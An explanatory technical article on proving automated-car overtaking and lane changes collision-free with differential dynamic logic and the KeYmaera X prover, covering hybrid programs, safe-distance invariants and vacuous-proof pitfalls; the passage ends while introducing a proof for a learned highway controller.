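# Proving overtaking and lane changes by autonomous vehicles safe with hybrid-system logics

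## Why overtaking is hard to prove safe, and what such a proof consists of

Overtaking is the manoeuvre in which a vehicle leaves its lane, passes a slower vehicle and moves back in front of it. It is among the riskier things drivers do and among the hardest to automate. *Systematic review of overtaking maneuvers with autonomous vehicles* (Ortega, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that it accounts for 4 to 10 per cent of collisions. Developers of automated cars gain most of their confidence in control software by testing it on roads or in simulation. A smaller group of mathematicians and engineers instead writes a mathematical model of the cars, the road and the control software, then proves that no behaviour of the model ends in a collision.

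Such a proof is difficult for a car because the car moves continuously while its computer decides at separate moments whether to brake, accelerate or change lane. Researchers call a system that mixes these two kinds of change a *hybrid system*, and they have built logics for reasoning about such systems. The most studied is differential dynamic logic (dL), which the computer scientist André Platzer developed with many collaborators.

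### The manoeuvre and its three phases

The *ego car* is the automated car that we want to prove safe, and the *lead car* is the slower car that it follows or overtakes. Ortega and colleagues, who reviewed 51 papers on complete overtaking manoeuvres, divide the manoeuvre into moving out, passing and moving back. The ego car moves into the neighbouring lane, where traffic may run in the same or the opposite direction, drives straight until it has passed the lead car, and then returns. The manoeuvre ends when the ego car is wholly in its original lane again.

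The separation that two cars need changes during an overtake. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes for a straight road with two lanes in the same direction, using coordinates that travel with the lead car. While the ego car moves out, it could hit the back of the lead car, so it needs a lengthways gap. This gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the ego car covers in a minimum headway time, so it grows with the ego car's speed. During the pass, the cars are side by side and only a sideways distance separates them. It is slightly more than a car's width, because a turning car takes up more of the road. When the ego car moves back, it needs a lengthways gap again, but the lead car is now behind it, so the gap has to grow with the lead car's speed.

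### Why following a car is easier

Following a car in one lane is a much smaller problem than overtaking because it allows three simplifications that all fail in overtaking. A position and a speed describe each car. Safety is a single inequality, which requires the ego car's front to stay behind the lead car's rear. And if the initial gap is long enough, the ego car can always stay safe by braking when in doubt.

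The ego car has to steer, so its model needs a sideways position and a heading. Yu and colleagues use the common "bicycle model", which merges the left and right wheels into one. A car with speed v and heading ψ then moves along the road at v cos ψ and across it at v sin ψ. Sines and cosines complicate the proof because the automatic procedures that dL proofs rely on handle polynomials.

The safety condition also changes its logical shape. Let x be a car's position along the road and y its position across it, let L and W be the length and width of a car, and mark the ego car with e and the lead car with l. Two cars parallel to the road do not touch if

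|x_e − x_l| > L **or** |y_e − y_l| > W.

The ego car is safe while it is clear of the lead car either lengthways or sideways. Neither condition holds throughout a complete overtaking manoeuvre, so a proof has to show that at least one holds at every instant. The delicate moments are the switches between them, because the ego car must be clear sideways before it closes the gap behind the lead car, and clear in front before it closes the gap to the side. The safe positions form a ring around the lead car, which no single linear inequality can describe.

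Once the ego car is beside the lead car, braking does not immediately restore a safe position, because the lead car occupies the stretch of lane that the ego car would need. Highway engineers have studied this problem for human drivers on two-lane roads. *Passing Sight Distance Criteria* (2008), from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), concludes that a driver can abandon a pass easily and safely in its early stages. *New and Improved Model of Passing Sight Distance on Two-Lane Highways* places the end of this period at a "critical position", where finishing the pass and abandoning it require the same length of visible road. According to *Passing Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's design manual, the critical position generally occurs about 40 per cent of the way through the manoeuvre. The manual's figures assume that the driver takes one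 second to decide to abort and then brakes at 11.2 feet per second squared (3.4 metres per second squared).

An automated car faces the same choice. Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* that overtaking a parked or steadily moving car amounts to two lane changes in a row, but only if no oncoming traffic can appear. Their planner therefore has an explicit "abort" mode alongside lane keeping, following and overtaking. It switches between modes using simple rules, though they concede that deciding when to start and when to abort is not trivial, since it depends on the limits of perception and on uncertain measurements. Besides tracking distance, a safety proof must therefore show that the car can still finish or retreat at every moment of the manoeuvre.

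Other drivers' decisions make safety harder to prove. According to Yu and colleagues, many earlier controllers assume that the lead car's speed is known or constant. But a human driver may speed up while the ego car is alongside, which prolongs the pass and shrinks the gap at its end. Yu and colleagues consider such responses hard to predict with confidence in real time, so they estimate from recorded traffic on German motorways how drivers respond to being overtaken, and design the controller to limit the probability of a collision. A proof of the kind described here instead assumes a limit on what the other driver can physically do and must cover every choice within it. Game versions of dL go further and model that driver as a player who chooses their own moves.

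Last, the lead car is rarely the only other car nearby. *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, a 2026 paper on racing cars, gives the simplest formulation for several opponents. It draws an ellipse around each opponent, longer the faster the ego car is closing in, and counts a position as safe only if it lies outside all of them. Each extra car adds an either-or condition, so the number of cases multiplies. If the ego car can be clear of another car by being behind it, ahead of it, to its left or to its right, then three other cars give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, though many of them are impossible on a real road. Palatti and colleagues drop the simplest obstacle constraint, one straight line that shifts during the manoeuvre, because it cannot represent several vehicles.

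### Tests sample, proofs cover

Testing can be quite systematic. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) turns Rule 162 of the British Highway Code, on making sure the road ahead is clear before overtaking, into a formula that a computer can check during a test. This required splitting the manoeuvre into pulling out, passing and cutting in, and working out how far away an oncoming vehicle must be for all three to fit. Calibrating the check was also difficult, because one that assumes a relaxed overtaking manoeuvre can register a violation where a brisker one would have been safe.

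Even a thorough check of a test run covers only that run. Speeds, gaps and reaction times are real numbers with infinitely many combinations, and a test campaign can try only finitely many. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) turn to proof because testing and simulation are not exhaustive and so cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all scenarios. A proof represents speed and braking rate by the symbols v and B, and holds for every value that its assumptions allow.

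A middle way is to use software to compute numerically the set of all states that a model can reach. Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, writes that this is more automatic than proving, but typically works from a small region of starting states and over a fixed stretch of time. A dL proof has no such time limit, but it covers only the model, so its value for a real car depends on how closely the model resembles the car.

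### Hybrid programs and the logic dL

Proving something about a hybrid system in dL starts with writing the system as a *hybrid program*, a short program in which differential equations can appear as statements alongside the usual ones. Hybrid programs are built from six basic constructions.

| Statement | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e at once | a := −B (start braking) |
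| ?Q | continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run | ?(v ≤ 30) |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true | x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0 |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β | a := A ∪ a := −B |
| α; β | runs α and then β | a decision, then motion |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, possibly none | a whole drive |

The prime marks a rate of change, so x′ = v, v′ = a describes ordinary motion with acceleration a. The condition after "&" is the *domain* of the equation. Here, v ≥ 0 keeps a braking car from rolling backwards once it has stopped.

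A hybrid program does not fix which branch of α ∪ β runs, how long the motion lasts or how often a loop repeats. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives two reasons for leaving these choices open. One cannot know what the car in front will do, so the model should include all of its options. It can also help to leave choices open for one's own car, because a proof that permits the controller either to accelerate or to brake covers every controller that picks between the two. The statement a := * gives a an arbitrary value, which a test can then restrict. For example, a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) describes a driver who may choose any acceleration between full braking and full throttle.

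dL has two operators for making claims about programs. The *box* formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state. The *diamond* formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. Boxes express safety, for example that no run ends in a collision. Diamonds express that a goal is reachable, for example that the ego car can get in front of the lead car. Both matter for overtaking, since a car that never leaves its lane satisfies many safety formulas without overtaking.

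### A car and a stop line

The smallest useful example has one car and no traffic. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, use it to teach the method. A car at position x with speed v approaches a stop line at position s, and its brakes slow it at rate B. Braking to a standstill takes v/B seconds, during which the car covers v²/(2B). So it can still stop in time if

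x + v²/(2B) ≤ s.

At 20 metres per second with B = 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. The claim in dL, for B > 0, is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ s → [x′ = v, v′ = −B & v ≥ 0] x ≤ s.

This can be proved by solving the differential equation, but it is neater to look at how the left-hand side changes as the car brakes. The position x grows at rate v, and the term v²/(2B) changes at rate 2v·(−B)/(2B) = −v. These rates cancel, so x + v²/(2B) stays constant until the car stops. If the sum was at most s at the start, it still is, and because v²/(2B) is never negative, x is at most s too.

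A real controller does more than brake. Suppose it may also accelerate at rate A, and that it makes a fresh decision at least every ε seconds. Before accelerating it must be sure that ε seconds later it can still stop. Writing E for the condition

x + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ s,

the hybrid program is

```
( ( (?E; a := A) ∪ a := −B );
  t := 0;
  {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*
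```

The variable t is a clock, and its bound in the domain ensures that the controller runs again in time. For the car above, with A = 2 and ε = 0.5 seconds, E requires 54.35 metres to the line, compared with 40 for immediate braking. Quesel and colleagues warn against replacing the extra term with a fixed safety margin, since no constant is large enough for every speed and reaction time.

The program's loop can run any number of times, so the proof cannot check each round separately. It instead uses a *loop invariant*, a condition J that holds at the start and that each round preserves. Here J is x + v²/(2B) ≤ s together with v ≥ 0. The proof must show three things. First, the starting conditions imply J, which is true because the theorem assumes J at the start. Second, if J holds before a round, J still holds afterward. Third, J implies x ≤ s, which is true because v²/(2B) is never negative.

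Only the middle obligation takes work to prove, and the proof has two cases. If the car brakes, x + v²/(2B) stays constant, as before. If it accelerates for a time t, that quantity grows by (A/B + 1)(At²/2 + vt). This growth is largest at t = ε, and E guarantees room for that much. So J holds after any number of rounds.

The formula for E can be found from a failed proof attempt. Quesel and colleagues begin with a controller that may accelerate at any time and try to prove it safe. The attempt fails, and the prover produces a counterexample in which a car 23 units short of the line at speed 986 is 75.79 units past it 0.1 time units later. The unfinished proof also yields a formula that would have completed it, B ≥ v²/(2(s − x)), which is the stopping condition rearranged.

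### What KeYmaera X does

One can do all this by hand for a car and a line. With two cars, steering and several phases, there are soon too many cases for this to be practical, and a mistake in one could go unnoticed. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks proofs in dL. The user enters a formula such as the one above, and the prover breaks it down using axioms. For example, [α ∪ β]P is equivalent to [α]P ∧ [β]P, so if another vehicle may accelerate or brake, both cases have to be safe. Similar axioms remove sequences and assignments. The prover replaces a differential equation with its solution or reasons about rates of change, as in the braking argument. This leaves arithmetic with real numbers, which an algorithm can decide.

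That algorithm's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and every additional car adds variables. Moreover, no procedure can decide every question about hybrid systems. People therefore still supply the loop invariant in difficult cases and guide the search with scripts called *tactics*. Even so, the proofs get large. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), one safety proof for a car controller took 25,689 elementary steps, which the prover completed in about 16 seconds, including about 7 seconds of arithmetic.

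The prover's designers kept the core on which its soundness depends small. In 2019 Platzer put it at under 2,000 lines of code, which contain the axioms, word for word, and a mechanism for substituting into them. Tactics, automation and the user interface lie outside the core, so a faulty tactic can fail to find a proof but cannot make the core accept a false one. Researchers have also proved in Isabelle and Coq, two independent general-purpose proof assistants, that dL's rules are sound, meaning that everything provable is true. According to Platzer in 2025, users must still trust the core's source code and the external software, Mathematica or Z3, that decides the arithmetic. Verified algorithms for that arithmetic exist, but they cannot yet match that software on harder polynomials.

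*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a study of the open-source driving system Autoware, redid older proofs from scratch in KeYmaera X 5.1.2 because recent releases lacked several of the tactics they used. The structure of the argument carried over. Changes to the prover can stop a proof script from working even though the theorem is still true.

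### Why every theorem begins with "if"

The collision theorems for lane changes and overtaking have the same form as the stop-line theorem, "initial conditions → [program] guarantee". The theorems need the initial conditions. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives the plainest reason, which is that no controller can guarantee safety if an obstacle may appear directly in front of a moving car. A proof therefore has to assume that the world does not behave in certain ways.

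Some assumptions are stated explicitly to the left of the arrow, and others are built into the program. The example assumes that the car starts far enough away to stop, that its brakes always deliver B, that the computer never takes longer than ε to decide and knows position and speed exactly, and that the stop line does not move. One can weaken such assumptions, but the car then usually needs more distance. Quesel and colleagues let the braking strength vary between a guaranteed minimum b and a maximum B, and the stopping distance then has to be calculated with b. If the car above is guaranteed only 4 metres per second squared of braking, it needs 50 metres to stop.

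The theorem is only about the program text. Platzer's 2019 overview points out that renaming the file of a proved bouncing-ball model to "car" makes no car safer. Whether brakes, sensors and other drivers behave as the model assumes is an empirical question, which monitoring the car while it drives can partly answer.

Assumptions can also be too strong, and this error is harder to see because the proof still succeeds. Quesel and colleagues model a cruise control that should never exceed a set speed, and put that limit into the domain of the differential equation. The proof succeeds even after they replace the controller with one that always accelerates, because the model makes speeding impossible whatever the controller does. A test that can never pass has the same effect, because it discards every run and so makes any claim about all runs trivially true.

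Selvaraj and colleagues describe two forms of this problem in automated driving. In one, the model of the surroundings adapts to the controller, so a car that never brakes counts as "safe" because obstacles always move out of its way. In the other, the assumptions rule out every situation in which the controller has to act. They prove that neither error can let a faulty controller pass verification if certain conditions relating the assumptions to the loop invariant hold. In *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) analyze a finished proof to detect which constraints in a dL formula are vacuous or stricter than necessary, and to suggest changes to them that preserve the proof.

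## Writing two cars and a lane change as a hybrid program

The program below replaces the stop line with a lead car whose driver decides how it moves, and lets the ego car move sideways as well as forwards. It is an illustration built from parts that published models share, and is small enough to check by hand. Published proofs use similar programs with more cars, curved paths or limited tyre grip.

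### The program

Two cars of length L and width W drive on a straight road. The ego car's centre is at x_e along the road and y_e across it, and the lead car's centre is at x_l and y_l. The cars have speeds v_e and v_l and accelerations a_e and a_l. The ego car overtakes on the left and also has a sideways speed w, which is positive to the left.

```
( a_e := *; ?(−B ≤ a_e ≤ A);
  w := *;   ?(−U ≤ w ≤ U);
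  ?Permit;
  a_l := *; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A);
  t := 0;
  { x_e′ = v_e, v_e′ = a_e, y_e′ = w,
    x_l′ = v_l, v_l′ = a_l, t′ = 1
    & v_e ≥ 0 ∧ v_l ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*
```

The first three lines are the ego car's controller. It picks any acceleration between full braking and full throttle and any sideways speed up to U in either direction. The test Permit then rejects the dangerous combinations. Most of the effort goes into finding the right Permit.

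The fourth line models the lead car, whose driver may brake hard in one round and accelerate in the next. The ego car's controller can read the lead car's position and speed but not the acceleration its driver has just chosen. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, model the car in front the same way. They note that the two controllers read and write separate variables, so the program can run them in either order.

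In the remaining lines, both cars move for at most T seconds before the next decision. A variable without an equation stays constant, so leaving out an equation for y_l amounts to assuming that the lead car never drifts across the road.

Control comes before motion in every round. Platzer (2013) explains in the lecture notes *Events & Delays* that if motion came first, the initial conditions would have to guarantee that the controls were already set safely. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* also models the vehicle as a loop of one control step followed by motion.

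The claim to prove is

Start → [program] ( |y_e − y_l| ≥ W **or** |x_e − x_l| ≥ L ).

The box refers only to the state in which a run ends, but it also covers collisions during the motion. As Prebet and Platzer (2026) point out in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, a differential equation may stop after any length of time, so a condition that holds at every possible end holds throughout. The inequalities use ≥ rather than >, so two cars that just touch count as safe. Making L and W slightly larger than the real cars' dimensions removes that case.

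### How far behind is far enough

Leave steering aside for the moment and suppose that the ego car follows the lead car in its lane. Call x + v²/(2B), the place where a car would come to rest if it braked at B from now on, its *stopping point*. The stop-line proof relied on this point standing still under full braking. At any other acceleration a it moves at the rate

v(1 + a/B).

No car in the model can brake harder than B, so a car's stopping point never moves backwards. When a car accelerates at its maximum rate A, its stopping point advances 1 + A/B times as fast as the car.

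That settles every choice the lead driver can make. Whatever the driver does, the lead car's stopping point stays where it is or moves away from the ego car. The ego car is therefore safe under full braking if its own stopping point lies at least a car's length short of the lead car's:

x_e + v_e²/(2B) + L ≤ x_l + v_l²/(2B).

A controller that may also accelerate needs the same extra term as at the stop line, for the distance its stopping point can advance in T seconds. Adding it to the left-hand side gives the safe-distance condition for the follower:

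x_e + v_e²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + v_e·T) + L ≤ x_l + v_l²/(2B).

The stopping-point condition also needs x_e + L ≤ x_l, which states that the ego car is behind the lead car. Without it, the stopping-point condition can hold while the cars overlap, if the lead car is fast enough that its stopping point lies far ahead. This second condition stays true as long as the first does. If the ego car's nose passed the lead car's tail while the stopping points were still in order, the lead car would have to be faster, so the gap would be growing at that moment and could not have just closed.

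Suppose an ego car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) behind a lead car at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), with acceleration A = 2 m/s², braking B = 6 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The ego car needs 64.3 metres to stop and the lead car needs 41.2 metres. If the ego car accelerates at full throttle for half a second before braking, it covers 14.1 metres in that time and its stopping point moves forward by 18.9 metres. The gap between the bumpers must therefore be at least 64.3 + 18.9 − 41.2 = 42.0 metres. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

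| Assumptions, at the same speeds | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake at once, no delay | 23.1 m |
| T = 0.5 s | 42.0 m |
| T = 1 s | 61.5 m |
| T = 0.5 s, ego car sure of only 4 m/s², lead car may brake at 6 | 76.5 m |
| T = 0.5 s, lead car standing still | 83.2 m |

The fourth row is the realistic one, because we can't expect all cars to brake equally well. Like Quesel and colleagues at the stop line, Loos and colleagues allow for the difference by using a guaranteed and a maximum braking rate. They proved the condition for two cars, treated as points, in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Their proof splits both the lead driver's and the follower's choices into braking, coasting and accelerating. In the branch they describe in detail, they first prove the worst case, in which the lead car brakes at B and the follower accelerates at A, and then show that every milder pairing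 leaves more room.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to prove the same formula for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of distance rules for automated cars. They also proved that with any shorter gap, some run of the model ends in a collision, a claim that uses the diamond operator rather than the box. Reducing the 42 metres therefore requires a stronger assumption, such as a faster controller or a limit on how hard the lead car can brake.

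### Clear sideways, safely behind or safely ahead

The proof for a lane change needs a loop invariant that holds throughout the manoeuvre. The safety condition is too weak because it allows the ego car to be one metre behind the lead car and 20 km/h faster, and the cars will then collide if the lead driver brakes. The safe-distance condition is too strong because it becomes false as soon as the ego car draws level with the lead car.

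The solution is a condition with three alternatives. Write Safe(f, g) for "car f is safely behind car g", meaning x_f + L ≤ x_g together with x_f + v_f²/(2B) + L ≤ x_g + v_g²/(2B). Write d for the sideways distance y_e − y_l. The invariant is

d ≥ W **or** Safe(e, l) **or** Safe(l, e).

The ego car is safely behind the lead car, clear of it sideways, or safely ahead of it. An overtaking manoeuvre goes through these conditions in that order, and at each changeover the old condition and the new one must both hold.

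Loos and Platzer (2011) used an either-or invariant of this kind for a simpler problem in *Safe Intersections*, where they proved that a car never stands in a crossing while its light is red. Their invariant is that, whenever the light is red, the car has already passed it or can still stop before it. With that invariant, the proof took 4,142 steps, nine of them manual.

### When the car may move sideways

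Permit must allow only choices that keep the invariant true for the next T seconds. Room(f, g) is the stronger version of Safe(f, g), with the extra term (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + v_f·T) on the left. A choice passes Permit if it fits at least one row of this table.

| Ego car's situation | Test | Choices that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the lead car and staying there | d ≥ W and d + wT ≥ W | any acceleration |
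| Behind, with room for another round | Room(e, l) | any acceleration, any sideways speed |
| Behind, without that room | Safe(e, l) | full braking, or standing still once stopped; any sideways speed |
| Ahead, with room for the other car's next round | Room(l, e) | any acceleration, any sideways speed |
| Already ahead in the same lane | d < W and Safe(l, e) | any acceleration, any sideways speed |

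In the top row, the sideways distance changes at a constant rate, so if it is at least W at the start and end of the round, it is at least W throughout. The two rows for a car behind follow from the argument about stopping points, and the fourth row follows from the same argument with the cars exchanged. The last row depends on the overtaken driver. At least one choice always passes the test, because a car that is clear can hold its sideways position, a car behind can brake, and a car ahead can make any choice.

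A small mistake in such a table can make the controller unsafe. If the second row tested Safe instead of Room, the car could accelerate for half a second when the gap is so small that only immediate braking is safe. The attempt to prove the invariant would fail at that case. Selvaraj and colleagues modelled several variants of the decision logic for a driving feature that keeps to its lane, and their proofs revealed that subtle changes to the logic created safety-critical edge cases.

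The ego car may move sideways from behind the lead car whenever it may accelerate there, and it may always move sideways while braking. But it must stay safely behind until d reaches W. Suppose W is 2 metres and the car moves across at 1 metre per second. It then needs 2 seconds, or four rounds, to get clear. If both cars hold their speeds of 100 and 80 km/h, the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres every second, and at the start of the fourth round it must still be 42.0 metres. The car therefore needs a starting gap of at least 50.3 metres to pull out without braking. If the lead driver brakes halfway through, the test for the second row fails and the ego car must brake while straddling the line. The invariant still holds, because a car that is safely behind is safe whatever its sideways position.

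Each additional car in the neighbouring lane needs its own copy of the invariant, and a choice has to satisfy all copies at once.

With lanes 3.5 metres wide, the car starts moving back at d = 3.5. At 1 metre per second, the first three rounds end at 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and the top row covers all three without any condition on the lengthways gap. The fourth round would end at 1.5, so before it begins the car needs Room(l, e), which means enough space for the overtaken car to accelerate for a whole round and still stop behind the overtaking car.

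At the speeds above, the ego car needs almost no gap to cut in. After half a second of full throttle, the overtaken car's stopping point is 56.3 metres ahead of its current position. The ego car's stopping point is 64.3 metres ahead of its own position. The ego car would therefore stop ahead of the overtaken car even if it cut in bumper to bumper, so the only remaining requirement is that the cars do not overlap. This result rests on a demanding assumption about the other driver.

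### What the overtaken driver has to do

Once the ego car is back in its lane, the overtaken car is the follower. The fourth line of the program still lets the follower's driver choose any acceleration in any round, so the driver may accelerate into the ego car's rear as soon as the ego car slows down. Safe(l, e) then fails, so the theorem does not hold. The ego car cannot prevent this by its own choices unless it never slows down again.

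The theorem therefore needs an assumption about the overtaken driver, and the natural one is the rule that the ego car obeyed before. Extend the fourth line to

```
a_l := *; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A);
?( d ≥ W ∨ x_e ≤ x_l ∨ Room(l, e) ∨ a_l = −B ∨ (v_l = 0 ∧ a_l = 0) )
```

The lead driver may choose freely while the ego car is beside or behind. When the ego car is ahead in the same lane, the lead driver may choose freely only if there is enough room, and must otherwise brake or stay stopped. With this line, the case in the last row of the table also preserves the invariant, which completes the proof.

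Published models divide duties in the same way. In the rules that Strauss and Mitsch formalised, the follower is responsible for not hitting the car in front. In the motorway model of Loos and colleagues, every car runs the same controller, so the car behind keeps its distance by construction.

On a real road, the overtaken driver is often a human who takes longer than half a second to react. If that driver needs 1.5 seconds, Room(l, e) requires a gap of 24.3 metres where it previously required none. If the overtaken car can also be relied on for only 4 metres per second squared of braking, while the ego car may brake at 6, the required gap rises to 50.8 metres. If the designer's assumptions about reaction time and braking are too optimistic, the theorem is still valid but doesn't cover real drivers. In game logics, the question is instead whether the ego car has a winning strategy against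 the other driver's moves.

### Proofs that succeed for want of runs

The test in the overtaken driver's line is also the easiest place to get the model wrong. Suppose the modeller shortens it to ?(d ≥ W ∨ x_e ≤ x_l ∨ Room(l, e)) because it seems reasonable to assume that drivers keep their distance. If a reckless ego car then cuts in one metre ahead of a faster car, the overtaken driver has no choice that passes the test, so the run ends before either car moves. The collision never happens in the model, so the reckless controller counts as safe. If the modeller restores the option to brake, the run continues, the cars collide and the proof fails, as it should.

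Selvaraj and colleagues worked through a milder version of this mistake, in which a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. Each round first assigns the obstacle a position, and a test keeps only positions for which the car can still brake in time. The controller approves an acceleration if the car cannot reach the obstacle within the next period, but it does not check whether the car can still stop afterwards.

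Let the period be 1 second, the maximum acceleration 2 metres per second squared, and the obstacle 1 metre ahead of a stationary car. The planner requests an acceleration of 1.8 and the controller approves it. A second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 metres per second. At the assumed braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 0.54 metres to stop. The next round then begins by testing the obstacle's position. The true position fails the test, so the model discards the run in which the obstacle stays put. The only remaining runs are those in which the obstacle has jumped out of the way, and KeYmaera X accepts the controller with the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle".

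To fix this, the invariant must hold only in states that allow the obstacle to stay where it is. "Can still brake before the obstacle" meets this condition, but "has not passed the obstacle" does not. With the stronger invariant, the proof fails for the faulty controller and succeeds for a corrected one, whose test uses the sum of the distance covered in one period and the braking distance from the resulting speed, as in the follower's condition above.

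Their other example assumes too much about the planner, the component that proposes accelerations. If the planner never requests a speed-up that would carry the car beyond its current braking distance within one period, the model is safe whatever the safety controller does. This problem can be detected by deleting the controller and trying the proof again. If the invariant still holds, the original proof established nothing about the controller. Checking that the program has at least one run does not detect the problem, because the program has many runs.

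Runs can also disappear because a controller has no option left. Carnegie Mellon University's *15-424/15-624 Lab 2* (2013), a student exercise on following a car, warns of this problem in a controller that can only accelerate or brake. A stopped car cannot brake further, since the condition v ≥ 0 forbids rolling backwards. If it is also too close to the car ahead to accelerate, time cannot pass and the program is stuck. The third row of the table therefore includes standing still.

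Checking a single round is not enough to rule this out. Prebet and Platzer give the program ?(x = 0); x := 1, which runs once but blocks on the second round of a loop. The reliable check is to prove that whenever the invariant holds, some action passes its test. *CESAR* (2023) computes *control envelopes* (the sets of actions that a proof permits in each state) and requires a correct solution to have this property as well as safety. For models written by hand, Quesel and colleagues recommend the simpler habit of giving the controller one branch without a test, usually braking.

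### Events and clocks

The program returns control to the computer after at most T seconds, which is called *time-triggered* control. In *event-triggered* control, the program instead interrupts the motion exactly when a specified event occurs. For the follower, that event would be the ego car's stopping point coming within a car's length of the lead car's. The domain of the differential equation would include the condition that this has not yet happened, and the controller would brake at that instant. With the ego car at 100 km/h and the lead car at 80 km/h, the required gap would then be 23.1 metres instead of 42.0, so the half-second control interval adds 18.9 metres.

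Event-triggered models are easier to prove safe, but no one can build them exactly. They require perfect detection of events, as Platzer explains in the textbook chapter *Events & Responses* (2018), so a sensor would have to watch the gap continuously. In his 2013 notes, he suggests that designers prove an event-triggered version first and then refine it into a time-triggered one, because any difficulty in the second step points to an event that a real computer would miss. The Carnegie Mellon exercise follows this order. Its lead car drives at constant speed in the event-triggered part and accelerates and brakes at will in the time-triggered part.

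A domain that ends the motion at an event can also rule out everything that happens after it. Quesel and colleagues' cruise control model had this fault, so its car could not speed however badly the controller behaved. They fix it by giving the car two copies of the same motion, one on each side of the event boundary, and including the boundary in both. The controller still gets to act at the boundary, but the car can cross it if the controller does nothing.

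Platzer shows that even the repaired version can fail. In his example, a paddle must keep a ball below a height of 5 by hitting it downwards somewhere between 4 and 5. With the motion properly split, the controller can react to the same event twice, and the second hit sends the ball back up. Letting the controller act only while the ball is rising fixes this.

Replacing the event with a clock that ticks once a second causes other failures. The ball can be at height 3 at one tick and 6 at the next. A controller that predicts the height at the next tick does better, but the ball may still rise above 5 and drop back between ticks. The follower's condition avoids this problem because a stopping point only moves forwards, so the worst moment of a round is always its end.

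The two-car program unintentionally lets the ego car's controller choose again early when a braking lead car stops. The domain requires v_l ≥ 0, so the motion ends for both cars at that moment, even if the controller's T seconds are not up. A real ego car would keep its old decision until the next cycle. The program omits this behaviour, though the stopping-point argument still covers it because a stationary car's stopping point does not move. To include it, the modeller can let the lead driver choose again and the motion continue without resetting the clock or running the ego car's controller.

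### Lane changes that take time

A simpler program would drop the sideways speed and let the ego car switch lanes in a single assignment, such as y_e := y_l + 3.5. Every inequality would be easier to prove, but the ego car would be clear of the lead car the moment it decided to change lanes, and the model would permit manoeuvres that no car can perform.

Suppose the ego car is doing 100 km/h and has closed to 23.1 metres behind a lead car doing 80 km/h, the smallest gap that the invariant allows at those speeds. In the simplified model, it may jump to the next lane and accelerate at once. In the model with a sideways speed, it may start to move across, but it must also brake fully. If the lead car keeps to 80 km/h, the ego car passes the test for acceleration again after two rounds of braking. By then it is doing 78 km/h, slower than the lead car, and is only halfway to being clear.

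Loos and colleagues model sideways movement by recording whether each car is present in each lane, rather than by using a y-coordinate. An instant lane change removes the car from the old lane and adds it to the new one at the same moment. In a gradual change, the car appears in the new lane first, counts as present in both while it straddles the line, and then disappears from the old one. Cars in both lanes must keep their distance from it throughout. This covers lane changes of any duration, but it treats a car with one wheel over the line as if it filled both lanes, and it leaves out steering.

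The sideways speed w in the two-car program is only a little closer to steering, because it can jump from full left to full right between two rounds and even lets a stationary car slide sideways. These impossible motions don't invalidate a safety proof, which only has to cover every possible motion. However, the program omits the delay before a real car stops moving sideways. This matters for the top row of the table, which relies on w = 0 being available in every round.

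Giving the car a limited sideways acceleration would correct this and add a sideways stopping distance to the condition d ≥ W. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rules of RSS for future work. They could prove the lengthways rules separately for each direction of travel because a car has to stop and change gear before it reverses, whereas a car drifting left can start to drift right without such a pause.

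## Keeping distance in one lane, with a proof for a learned highway controller

Without steering, the two-car program becomes a following problem, and researchers have proved safety for it in much more realistic detail than for the lane change. A recent example is a case study set by ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, in which a neural network trained in a simulator called highway-env decides when an ego car on a motorway brakes and accelerates. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer proved a family of controllers safe for trips of any length. They then used that proof to check two trained networks, and both failed.

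### One other car, ahead or behind

The model has the ego car and one other car on a straight lane. Both have length L, never reverse and never exceed a top speed V. The other car may choose any acceleration between −B_max and A_max at any moment. The ego car decides at least every T seconds, and the force of its brakes and engine varies. It can count on braking at B_min and accelerating at A_min, and may get more. In outline, the program is

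```
( a_o := *; ?(−B_max ≤ a_o ≤ A_max);
  ( egocontrol ∪ ?(t < t_e + T) );
  limit;
  { t′ = 1, x_o′ = v_o, v_o′ = a_o, x_e′ = v_e, v_e′ = a_e
    & 0 ≤ v_o ≤ V ∧ 0 ≤ v_e ≤ V ∧ t ≤ t_e + T } )*
```

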